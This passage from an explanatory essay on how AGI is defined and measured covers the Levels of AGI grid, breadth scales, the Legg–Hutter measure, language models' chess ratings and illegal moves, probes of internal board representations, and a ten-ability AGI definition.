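The grid almost completely clears up the argument over whether AGI already exists. Morris and colleagues note that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI corresponds to Emerging AGI, while OpenAI's much stricter definition is closer to Exceptional AGI, three rows away. Someone who says AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who says it is still years away may therefore agree about every existing system and only be using the term for different levels.

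The bottom two rows work less well. Calculator software beats everyone at arithmetic, so the percentile rule would make it Superhuman Narrow AI. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they don't regard it as AI. So someone must decide what counts as AI before measuring anything, which leaves room for the AI effect.

The Emerging row also covers a very wide range of ability, from roughly that of someone who has never learned the job to just below that of the median professional. Most of what people learn in a career falls within that range, so a general system could improve greatly without leaving the row.

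### Four systems on the grid

The placements of Stockfish and AlphaFold come from Morris and colleagues. The placements of the Waymo car and the language-model agent below are new judgements, and other people could reasonably disagree with them.

| System | Breadth | Depth | Whose placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | Narrow | Superhuman | Morris and colleagues |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Narrow | Superhuman | Morris and colleagues |
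| A Waymo driverless car | Narrow | At least Competent, in the areas it serves | New judgement |
| A language-model agent of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra in a good harness | General | Emerging or Competent, depending on what "most tasks" means | New judgement |

Chess is the easy case, because people and engines play by the same rules and have comparable ratings. Deep Blue sits one row lower than Stockfish, which seems right because it beat the world champion by only one game.

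AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and does so better than the world's top scientists. But a percentile ranking against people means less here than in chess, because biologists usually find a structure by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, rather than by thought alone. AlphaFold can therefore predict structures better than any person without outperforming laboratory experiments.

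Morris and colleagues say that a car able to drive itself everywhere, in all conditions, would probably be Exceptional or Superhuman Narrow AI. Waymo's cars serve only certain areas and can ask remote staff for help with unusual situations. Within those areas, with nobody at the wheel, they carry passengers through ordinary traffic as a typical licensed driver could, so a rating of "at least Competent" seems fair.

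A higher rating would require a comparison with the best drivers, and average crash rates don't provide one. Suppose nine drivers each have one crash per million miles and a tenth has eleven. Their average is two. A car with 1.5 crashes per million miles beats the average, but nine of the ten drivers are safer.

The agent clearly belongs in the general column, but its row depends on what share of tasks counts as "most tasks", which Morris and colleagues decline to specify. Suppose testers choose ten tasks and find the agent Superhuman at two, Expert at three, Competent at three and Emerging at two. It is then at least Expert at five tasks and at least Competent at eight. If "most tasks" means half of them, the agent is an Expert AGI. If it means 80%, the agent is a Competent AGI, and if it means 90%, the agent is still Emerging. Morris and colleagues think the right share is very high but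 probably below 100%, which rules out Expert for this agent and leaves Competent or Emerging.

"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether some tasks should be compulsory. It calls metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, and lists learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people think. If a test required all of these at the Competent level, an agent that learns little from experience would stay at the Emerging level no matter how good it was at mathematics.

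An agent's performance also depends on who uses it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people couldn't write prompts that produced its best results. An agent may likewise do excellent work for an engineer who has spent months learning to use it and mediocre work for everyone else.

Google DeepMind has since started on the missing list of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match. This improves on "most tasks", but someone still has to decide how good the system must be at each ability.

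### Degrees of breadth

The grid grades depth but treats breadth as a yes-or-no question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that breadth also comes in degrees, and propose five levels above zero. A first-level agent masters one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer that ability even to closely related tasks. A second-level agent masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games. A third-level agent works across fields that need different abilities, including language, logic and creative work. A fourth-level agent covers most fields of human thought, and a fifth-level agent covers all of them.

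These levels separate systems that the grid groups together. AlphaGo is at the first level and a Waymo car is at the second, because driving combines planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. Each of AlphaZero's trained networks also belongs at the first level, although the same training method produced them all.

The levels are still coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same level of breadth, although Claude could operate a computer and ChatGPT-3.5 could only chat. They capture that difference with three more scales, for autonomy (how much the agent does without direction), efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings, and how real those surroundings are) and the complexity of the goals it can pursue.

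| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale and higher on three of them. If all four scales matter, Claude therefore ranks higher regardless of which matters most. Claude and the Waymo car can't be ranked this way, because the car has more autonomy and more effect on the world, while Claude has more breadth. Mathematicians call this a partial order because some pairs can be ranked and others can't.

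Breadth and depth are also less separate than two axes suggest. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word "mastery" in their definition. Under both definitions, breadth depends on how high the target is. The ChatGPT of 2023 was very broad measured against an unskilled person but quite narrow measured against the median professional. Which of two systems is broader can therefore change with the standard used.

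### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue that adding axes doesn't go far enough. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and a system can do very well with some and very badly with others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to list them all and weigh them against each other, and they recommend abandoning the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

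They imagine someone trying to build a proper scale by sorting mental work into types of task, weighting each type, testing a system on all of them and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for severe weaknesses. The resulting "Model X" might rate the system's intelligence at 3.56. But there will always be a "Model Y", about as plausible, that gives a very different answer.

A small example shows how this happens. The scores are invented and give the percentage of tasks that each system does well.

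| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 95 | 60 |
| Drafting contracts | 70 | 65 |
| Organising events | 20 | 75 |
| Average with equal weights | 61.7 | 66.7 |
| Average with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 75 | 64 |

With equal weights, System B is more intelligent. If theorems count for 60%, System A is. Writing *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ for the three weights, A's lead over B is

35*w*₁ + 5*w*₂ − 55*w*₃

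If contracts always count for 20%, system A moves ahead once theorems count for more than about 48%. Nothing about the two systems determines how much theorems should count. A mathematics institute and a wedding planner would choose different weights, and both would be right for their purposes.

Penalising weaknesses doesn't remove the problem. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, gives A about 51 and B about 66. B scores higher because somebody decided that a severe weakness should lower the result a lot.

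The 57% that Todd quotes for GPT-5 on ten cognitive abilities also depends on how those abilities are weighted, and other weights would have given a different figure. The 100% that the definition requires does not depend on the weights, because a system that reaches human level on all ten abilities has the same average however they are weighted.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object that the human standard is parochial. They point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, and ask why apes aren't the standard. People cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nobody counts this against their intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more consistent on this point than Chen and colleagues, who kept human ability as their standard. But there is a good practical reason to measure machines against human work. Employers pay for that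 work, and people who want to know how AI will affect jobs need to know which tasks in those jobs it can do.

They build on another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI with superhuman abilities in some areas and serious deficits in others. She counts chatbots among them, and thinks they would have to be "dumbed down" in places to match a normal person exactly. She concludes that if we wait for a machine just like us to warn us of superintelligence, we might wait too long. Grace had reached much the same view by looking at the machine's worst skill.

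Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the comparison of intelligence to a mountain climb because they think intelligence has no well-defined summit and no three-quarter mark. Climbers who take different paths to a summit all pass the three-quarter mark. If intelligence worked the same way, a savant system might reach an overall human level with its own mixture of strengths, and a single scale could still apply.

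They seem right about systems like A and B, which each outperform the other on some tasks, but are less convincing about everything else. If A had scored higher on all three tasks, no set of positive weights could have ranked B above it. They also concede that chess machines and driverless cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". That ranking holds when the weights change, which is enough to justify calling these systems narrow. Someone could therefore call Stockfish narrow while refusing to say whether a language-model agent is more or less intelligent than an accountant.

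"Strange intelligence" is their name for abilities that don't come in the combinations familiar from people. They use the idea to caution both sides of the AGI debate against relying on single results. One bizarre mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has general intelligence either, because the test was made for humans and predicts other abilities only in them. This is good advice, but failures at many ordinary tasks still count against a system, and an employer can still reasonably reject a system for one failure if the job depends on that task.

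Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns the point about weights into a formal requirement. Generality there is an average:

*G*(*A*) = the expected value of Π(τ, *A*; *B*), for tasks τ drawn from μ

*A* is the system, Π is its score on a task, and *B* is its budget of computing, memory, time, training examples and tools. μ is a probability distribution that sets how often each kind of task comes up. It serves as the weights, so changing μ changes the average. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless it comes with a stated set of tasks, mix, scoring rule and budget. Brockman and Huang stated none of these when they announced AGI in September.

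Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as an AGI. This matters mainly for systems that barely pass. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the probability from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01. A system with an average of 0.905 could drop below a pass mark of 0.9, but one with 0.97 could not.

An average score can hide important differences between systems, even when the mix of tasks is fixed. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out in *On the Measure of a Model* that two systems with the same average may fail at very different tasks. Suppose both succeed at 80% of tasks, but one fails the hardest fifth and the other the easiest fifth. Most employers would much prefer the first system, because they could guess in advance which work to check.

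One proposal is to plot a system's success rate against task difficulty and measure generality as 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread of its successes along the difficulty axis. A system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing harder has a smaller spread than one whose successes are scattered, so it counts as more general. This captures predictability well, but it cannot rank systems by itself. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond has a spread of √(1/12) and a generality of about 3.5. One that solves every task up to difficulty 2 has a spread of √(8/12) and a generality of only about 1.2, although it can do everything the first can and more. Users of the measure would therefore also need to report how far up the axis a system gets, which again requires two numbers.

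### Jagged intelligence

Melanie Mitchell describes the same unevenness from the user's side in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. The phrase refers to AI systems that do excellent work on some problems but fail surprisingly on similar ones. She writes that people who are good at one skill are often good at related ones, but that this often isn't true of AI.

She illustrates this with a word problem that researchers at Apple used. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have? The size of the fruit is irrelevant, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Someone who wrongly subtracts the five small ones gets 185. In 2025 the researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with an irrelevant detail like this added than on the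 originals. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence that jaggedness exists than of where it lies in today's systems.

The word "jaggedness" is used for two different things. A model may prove a theorem and then fail to organise a party, which looks uneven because people find parties easier. If we ranked tasks by how hard they are for a computer, with long multiplication near the bottom and picking up a cup near the top, people would look jagged. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly say that this kind of unevenness depends on the human point of view. In the kiwi problem, however, adding a remark about the size of the fruit doesn't change the arithmetic, so a system that solves only one version is unreliable at a single task by anybody's standard.

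Mitchell's observation about related skills also explains why a single scale works tolerably well for people. If abilities rise and fall together, an average loses little information and the choice of weights hardly matters. Whether one scale suits AI systems therefore has to be settled partly by measurement, and recent evidence is mixed. Dhar and colleagues compared the same models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The trends differed considerably, and the better puzzle-solver was not always the model people liked more. However, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sees promise in "benchmark stitching", which combines results from many models and benchmarks to project general progress. A common scale could be useful for comparing language models with each other but still be misleading for comparing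 them with people.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter had offered a reply to the complaint about arbitrary weights long before Chilson and Schwitzgebel made it. Their informal definition of 2007 was already very close to the philosophers' own, and they went on to turn it into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far.
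- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the task, so a game of chess and a day's trading are both environments. (In Majumdar's formula the same letter stands for the mix of tasks.)
- *E* is the set of all computable environments, which are those that a computer program could produce. Rewards are never negative, and the total in any environment is at most 1.
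- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment described by a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count the most, though every computable environment has some weight. A chess engine that earns no reward in other environments scores very low, while an agent that can learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment collects reward in a huge number of them.

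This formula gives every agent a single number between 0 and 1, so any two agents can be compared. It also addresses the charge of parochialism, since it makes no reference to people. One rule sets all the weights, and it has a respectable basis in the old principle of preferring simpler explanations. Hutter had already defined an ideal agent, AIXI, which gets the highest possible score. Because the score is a weighted average, other agents can still beat AIXI in some environments.

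However, nobody can calculate the score. To find *K*(μ), one would have to check every shorter program and show that it doesn't produce the same environment. Some of those programs run for a very long time and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can distinguish the two. A researcher may raise an environment's weight by finding a shorter program, but in general can't be sure it is the shortest. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say that algorithms can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but that the ones guaranteed to do so remain impractical.

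The formula also doesn't specify a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. The length of the shortest program, and therefore the weight, depends on the machine, just as it depends on the programming language. The usual answer is that any such machine can imitate any other using a translator of fixed length, so *K* changes by at most a constant. But because *K* is in the exponent, a translator 100 bits long allows a weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

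A contrived reference machine can rank a chess engine above an agent with much broader abilities. Suppose any reference machine is modified so that the one-bit program "0" produces an environment whose only reward is 1 for beating a certain opponent at chess, while every other program works as before but needs an extra "1" at the front. The new machine can still run everything the old one could, but the chess environment has a weight of 1/2 and all the others together have less than 1/2. A chess engine that always beats that opponent therefore scores at least 1/2. An agent that could run a hospital and prove the Riemann hypothesis, but always loses to that opponent, scores less than 1/2.

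Nobody would choose that machine in good faith. But rejecting it means judging that chess doesn't deserve half the weight, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected that no scale can avoid such judgements. Genewein and colleagues admit that the choice of machine may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. They also mention that the environments could be limited to tasks of current or future human interest. That would make the score more relevant to products, since very few computable environments resemble a job, but someone would still have to choose the tasks.

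The measure does show that unlike minds can be ranked. It replaces thousands of separate decisions about weights with one decision about a machine, which determines everything else. But it doesn't set the point on the scale where AGI begins. Genewein and colleagues use the score only as background and define their labels by comparison with humans. In their definitions, AGI roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is the "Competent" row of the grid, and superintelligence has to outperform large groups of experts.

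### A destination without a border

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared reaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. People disagree about exactly where the Bay Area begins, but a driver can still head there, truthfully say it is getting closer, and know on reaching San Francisco that they have arrived. By this analogy, AGI can be a meaningful goal even if it is unclear whether some systems qualify.

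The term "human-level" can be vague and still have clear cases. A chess engine clearly falls outside the category, and a machine that could do every kind of desk work as well as an experienced professional would clearly fall inside it. Doubts about whether the agents of 2026 qualify show at most that they are near the border.

A single scale is less useful when people define AGI differently. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mean something different by the term than OpenAI does, so people need to say which definition they are using before they can argue about how far away AGI is.

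Irving's comparison also suggests an answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel. The Bay Area is a region on a two-dimensional map, and people can tell whether a car has reached it without ranking every town in California on a single scale. AGI could likewise be a region, made up of all the ability profiles that are good enough across enough human work. Two systems could both be in that region even if there is no answer to which is more intelligent.

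## What language models' chess shows about generality

A language model's losses to a chess engine are no evidence about whether it is general. General intelligence doesn't require mastery of every field, as Chen and colleagues pointed out, so a general system could be poor at chess. The usual definitions also don't compare machines with other machines, and even Bostrom's superintelligence only has to outperform people.

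Developers built language models to continue text and answer questions, so their chess shows how well they pick up a skill that nobody designed them for. It also shows whether they can apply rules that they can recite.

### GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text instead of chatting. When people gave it the start of a chess game record, it continued with good moves. Slatton (2023) put its strength at about 1800 Elo, roughly a good club player's level, after it beat Stockfish at a setting rated 1700 and lost respectably at one rated 2000. He had earlier hoped to get GPT-4 to about 1000 but "totally failed". Nicholas Carlini, a casual player, found that the new model could beat him, while GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making several illegal moves.

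Slatton saw no illegal moves from the new model. Mathieu Acher ran hundreds of games with different OpenAI models for *Debunking the Chessboard*. He estimated a similar strength, about 1750 Elo, but found illegal moves in 16% of games.

Chat models played far worse. Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?* describes matching early ones against a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games and won none, although it could ask for a list of the legal moves. By comparison, Saplin found that one random mover beats another in about 10% of games.

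The prompt explains part of this. According to Willison (2024), the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the 2023 model by changing the prompt. One of the two most effective changes was to include three examples of a position with a valid reply. A shortage of chess in the training text is not the explanation, since OpenAI has said that GPT-4's data included games by players rated above 1800.

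So some models could play better than they did, which makes poor play weaker evidence that a skill is missing. But a person who can play chess doesn't need three examples first. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Could illegal moves be explicitly prohibited in the prompt*, noticed that GPT also struggled when the same game was written in a different notation. Given everything else GPT could do, the commenter would have called it AGI already if it hadn't seemed to need to learn each thing separately.

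### The Kaggle tournament of August 2025

Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, held a three-day knockout chess tournament between eight general-purpose models in August 2025. The models played through text, without a chess engine or other tools. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they got no list of legal moves, had up to an hour for each move, and forfeited the game if they still hadn't produced a legal move after three retries.

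OpenAI's o3 won every round 4–0, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final. In *LLM chess*, the grandmaster Luke McShane (2025) called the play "woeful" and annotated a game from the final in which o3 gave away its queen on move 12. Grok blundered its own queen four moves later and eventually lost. McShane still thought the games were a huge step forward, because most ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

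Organisers based the proper ranking on more than 40 games between each pair of models. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 a rating of 1395.

Before the final, Elon Musk said that xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess", as the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reports. If that's true, Grok's wins in the earlier rounds are better evidence of general ability than wins by a model trained for the event would be.

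### Ratings in 2026

The models have improved a lot since then. In November 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* listed these results, using the rating scale of Lichess, a popular chess site.

| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% range | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
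| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

Each model receives the position, a drawing of the board in text characters, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. It replies with one move and is given no chess engine. After an illegal move, the model gets one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game. GPT-4's rating is far below the 400 that chessbenchllm assigns to a program that moves at random, probably because that program never forfeits by making illegal moves.

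Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds very roughly to 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That would make it a strong club player, far better than a typical adult but well short of a grandmaster. Its lead over Astra is uncertain because it has played only 13 games and their rating ranges overlap.

Top engines are much stronger still. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* links to news that Stockfish had passed 3700. Against an engine rated 3700, Gemini 4 Carbon's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½, is

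1 / (1 + 10^((3700 − 2243)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^3.64) ≈ 0.0002

That is about one point in 4,400 games. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so the gap between them is only approximate.

A fairer calculation rates both players on the same scale. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports a rating of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 32 games. It also rates the neural network from Leela, an open-source chess engine, playing without searching ahead. That rating was 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). At these ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be expected to score about one point in 93 games against the network.

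The same model's chess rating varies widely between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 2178 on chessbenchllm at its high setting, 1869 on a leaderboard that Doroshenko (2026) listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* in April, and 1149 on a benchmark called ChessBench. The tests use different scales and harnesses, so a language model's chess rating means little without a description of the test. Samples are also small because games are expensive. Bhaskar and colleagues often paid more than $15 for one game by GPT-5.6-Sol.

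### Illegal moves

Illegal moves are more direct evidence about generality than losses are. *ChessBench* (2026), an essay that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July using figures from the benchmark of the same name, argues that a player who moves a bishop through a pawn has lost track of the board. People who have learned the rules almost never do this, even if they play badly, but language models do it after training on more games than anyone could study. The essay concludes that they lack an adequate internal model of the board.

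Claude Fable 5.2's moves are legal 98.2% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will attempt an illegal move in about half of the games in which it makes 40 moves (1 − 0.982⁴⁰ ≈ 0.52). Gemini 4 Carbon would do so in about 8% of such games.

The essay's main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time on its own and 73% of the time when its prompt listed the legal moves. That evidence isn't decisive, because copying a move from a list takes no knowledge of the board, and the model still failed 27% of the time. Something else must have caused those failures, and formatting may be part of it. In *ChessArena* (2025), o3 gave a legal move on 47% of its turns without a list, but it gave an illegal move on only 1.6%. On the other 51%, its reply was in a format the software couldn't read.

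A much smaller model in the same tests, Qwen3-8B-Chess, fits the essay's diagnosis better. It made illegal moves 31% of the time without a list of legal moves and 0.2% of the time with one. Some models clearly do fail to work out which moves are legal, but not every rejected move is evidence of that failure.

### Looking for the board inside the network

A player can't rely on memory alone for long, because most games soon reach a position that nobody has recorded. Researchers have therefore looked inside small networks for signs that they represent where the pieces are. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained a language model only on the text of chess games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

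At each layer, this network represents its current state as 512 numbers. A linear probe is a formula that predicts one fact from those numbers, such as what is on a given square. There are 13 possibilities for each square: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either of two colours. For each possibility, the researcher fits 512 weights using positions where the answer is known. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and its prediction is the possibility with the highest total.

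Suppose there were only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the weights for a certain square were (1, 0) for "knight" and (0, 2) for "empty". The weighted totals would be 3 for "knight" and 2 for "empty", so the probe would classify the square as holding a knight.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on a chess model, using a measure that penalises both missing a piece and detecting one that isn't there. The probes worked only when they classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or the opponent, rather than as white or black. Probes of the first layer's output found very little of the board, which suggests that later layers compute the board position.

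Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the numbers and see whether the moves change. In the small example, subtracting twice the knight's weights turns (3, 1) into (1, 1). The totals are now 1 for a knight and 2 for an empty square, so the knight is gone from the internal board, although the game record in the prompt has not changed.

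After edits like this, Karvonen's model usually chose moves that were legal on the altered board. He also found a direction in the model's internal activations that tracked the players' skill, and shifting the activations along it multiplied the model's win rate by up to 2.6.

Researchers had already done much the same with Othello, a simpler board game. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), they edited a network's internal representation of the board, switching discs from one player to the other, and confirmed that the network's predictions used that representation. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes an Othello test limited to edits that change which moves are legal, so that the test would detect a network that ignored the edit.

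These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that training on text can produce only surface patterns. They also count against the broadest form of LeCun's view, since a network trained only to predict the next character of a game record learned a usable model of the board. But a chessboard has 64 squares and exact rules, and these networks were trained only on chess. A model of a hospital ward or a family argument would be much harder to learn, and probing a chess network cannot show that a general-purpose model has one.

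A model that represents the board internally can still play badly. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) tested one of Karvonen's models and rated it at about 2000 as White, but the model lost every game as Black, a gap no human player has. In its training games, a strong engine had always played White.

### A transformer that only plays chess

Researchers at DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, purely to judge chess moves. The network has 270 million adjustable numbers. For its training data, the researchers took positions from 10 million online games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The trained network estimates those chances itself and plays the move with the highest chance of winning, without looking ahead.

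*LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) gives its rating as 2895, while *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* estimates 2682. By either figure, it plays much better than any general-purpose language model in the 2026 tests. But it can't explain a move, play checkers or answer a question. So the architecture doesn't make a system general, and this system is as narrow as Deep Blue or AlphaZero.

Chess strength is a poor guide to general ability among language models too. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is outdated at most other work, still ranks above GPT-5.6-Sol of July 2026 on chessbenchllm. When Epoch AI (2025) published a set of chess puzzles in December 2025, no leading model solved as many as 40% of them, and the best score has since risen to 83%. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* shows that models improved unevenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156 on an index that combines many benchmarks and solved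 51% of the puzzles. An Anthropic model from the same month also scored 156 but solved only 21%, while an OpenAI model from two months earlier scored 157 and solved 60%.

Playing chess well is weak evidence that a language model is general. Training on game records can produce a system that plays well and does nothing else, and the training data of general-purpose models includes plenty of game records. The fact that one network learned chess along with law, cooking and French is better evidence.

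*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's rankings for both chess and Werewolf, a party game in which players talk, lie and try to identify the liars. The rankings compare the models only with one another, so they don't show how well either would do against people.

A stronger test would use a chess variant invented after the model's training ended, perhaps with a piece that moves in a new way. Most club players could apply the new rule at once and would soon adjust their plans. A model that did the same would be learning, since recalled openings would help it little.

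### When the system has an engine

All the ratings in the table come from tests in which the models had no chess engine. In ordinary use, an agent with internet access can download the engine Stockfish for free and play better than any human. Whether that counts as the agent's own ability depends partly on whether the agent or someone else set up the engine.

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton built QUEEN by connecting a small language model to the Leela chess network, so that it could use Leela's analysis of the position as it wrote. QUEEN explains its moves in English and has a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess. Novaknown objects that the language model is rated only 514 without the engine, and describes QUEEN as a language model that learned to put an engine's judgement into words.

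Novaknown is mostly right, but 2697 and 514 are the wrong scores to compare. The researchers tried removing Leela only early in training, when the complete system scored 1782. Another model that lost all 32 of its games also scored 514, so that is the lowest score on the test. Keeping Leela but skipping the training that taught the language model to read its signals gave 514 as well. Both Leela and that training were necessary, but the chess knowledge came from Leela and from Stockfish, which the researchers used to filter out bad moves during training. QUEEN is therefore a narrow system, though an excellent chess teacher.

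An agent that finds a chess engine for itself, rather than being given one, has to recognise that the job calls for an engine, install it, enter the position correctly and interpret the output. These are general skills that also help with using tax software and laboratory equipment. A fair rule would credit a system with help that it can get for itself, but not with help that people prepared for the particular test.

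Chess is useless for comparing agents with people if engines are allowed, because people can use them too, and observers learn almost nothing about either player from the result. Bostrom's human baseline includes the technological aids of 2014, when engines were already stronger than any grandmaster. A test of reasoning at the board has to ban engines, as human tournaments do, but an employer who just wants the best move should allow them.

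An agent could also write its own chess engine. Agents already build whole applications, and a basic engine needs only the rules, a formula for scoring positions and alpha-beta search. Deep Blue's designers deserved credit for its play even if they couldn't have beaten Kasparov themselves. An agent that writes a strong engine deserves the same kind of credit, though less of it, because it has seen many published engines in training.

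Letting a language model use a chess engine would be a fair answer to the complaint that language models play weak chess, but it works only for problems that a program can solve. No engine exists for deciding which of two applicants to hire, so an agent with that job has to rely on its own judgement.

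## What tests of breadth, new learning and paid work show

Most of the argument over AGI is about the range of things a system can do, and chess measures only one skill. Researchers have built tests for three of the disputed points: how many human mental abilities a system has, how quickly it learns something unfamiliar, and how often a client would accept its work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that the best-known measures of AGI measure different quantities, not the same one. A system can therefore do well on one test and badly on another even if both tests are sound.

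### Ten human abilities

The 57% that Todd quoted for GPT-5 comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who disagree about much else. Under the paper's definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult".

To turn this into a score, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it over about a century by giving people many different tests and finding which results correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from it, left out physical ones such as movement and touch, and gave each of the ten 10% of the total.

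| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0% | 7% |
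| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Give the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and recall facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk, repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out text quickly | 3% | 3% |
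| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each figure is a sum of smaller scores. GPT-5's 7% for reasoning consists of full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe (5% in total) and half marks for finding hidden rules (2% out of 4%). GPT-5 scored nothing on the adaptation task, worth 1%, which is to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback alone.

Mathematics and reasoning accounted for 13 of the 30 points between the two models, and sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, accounted for another 10. Neither model stored any new long-term memories.

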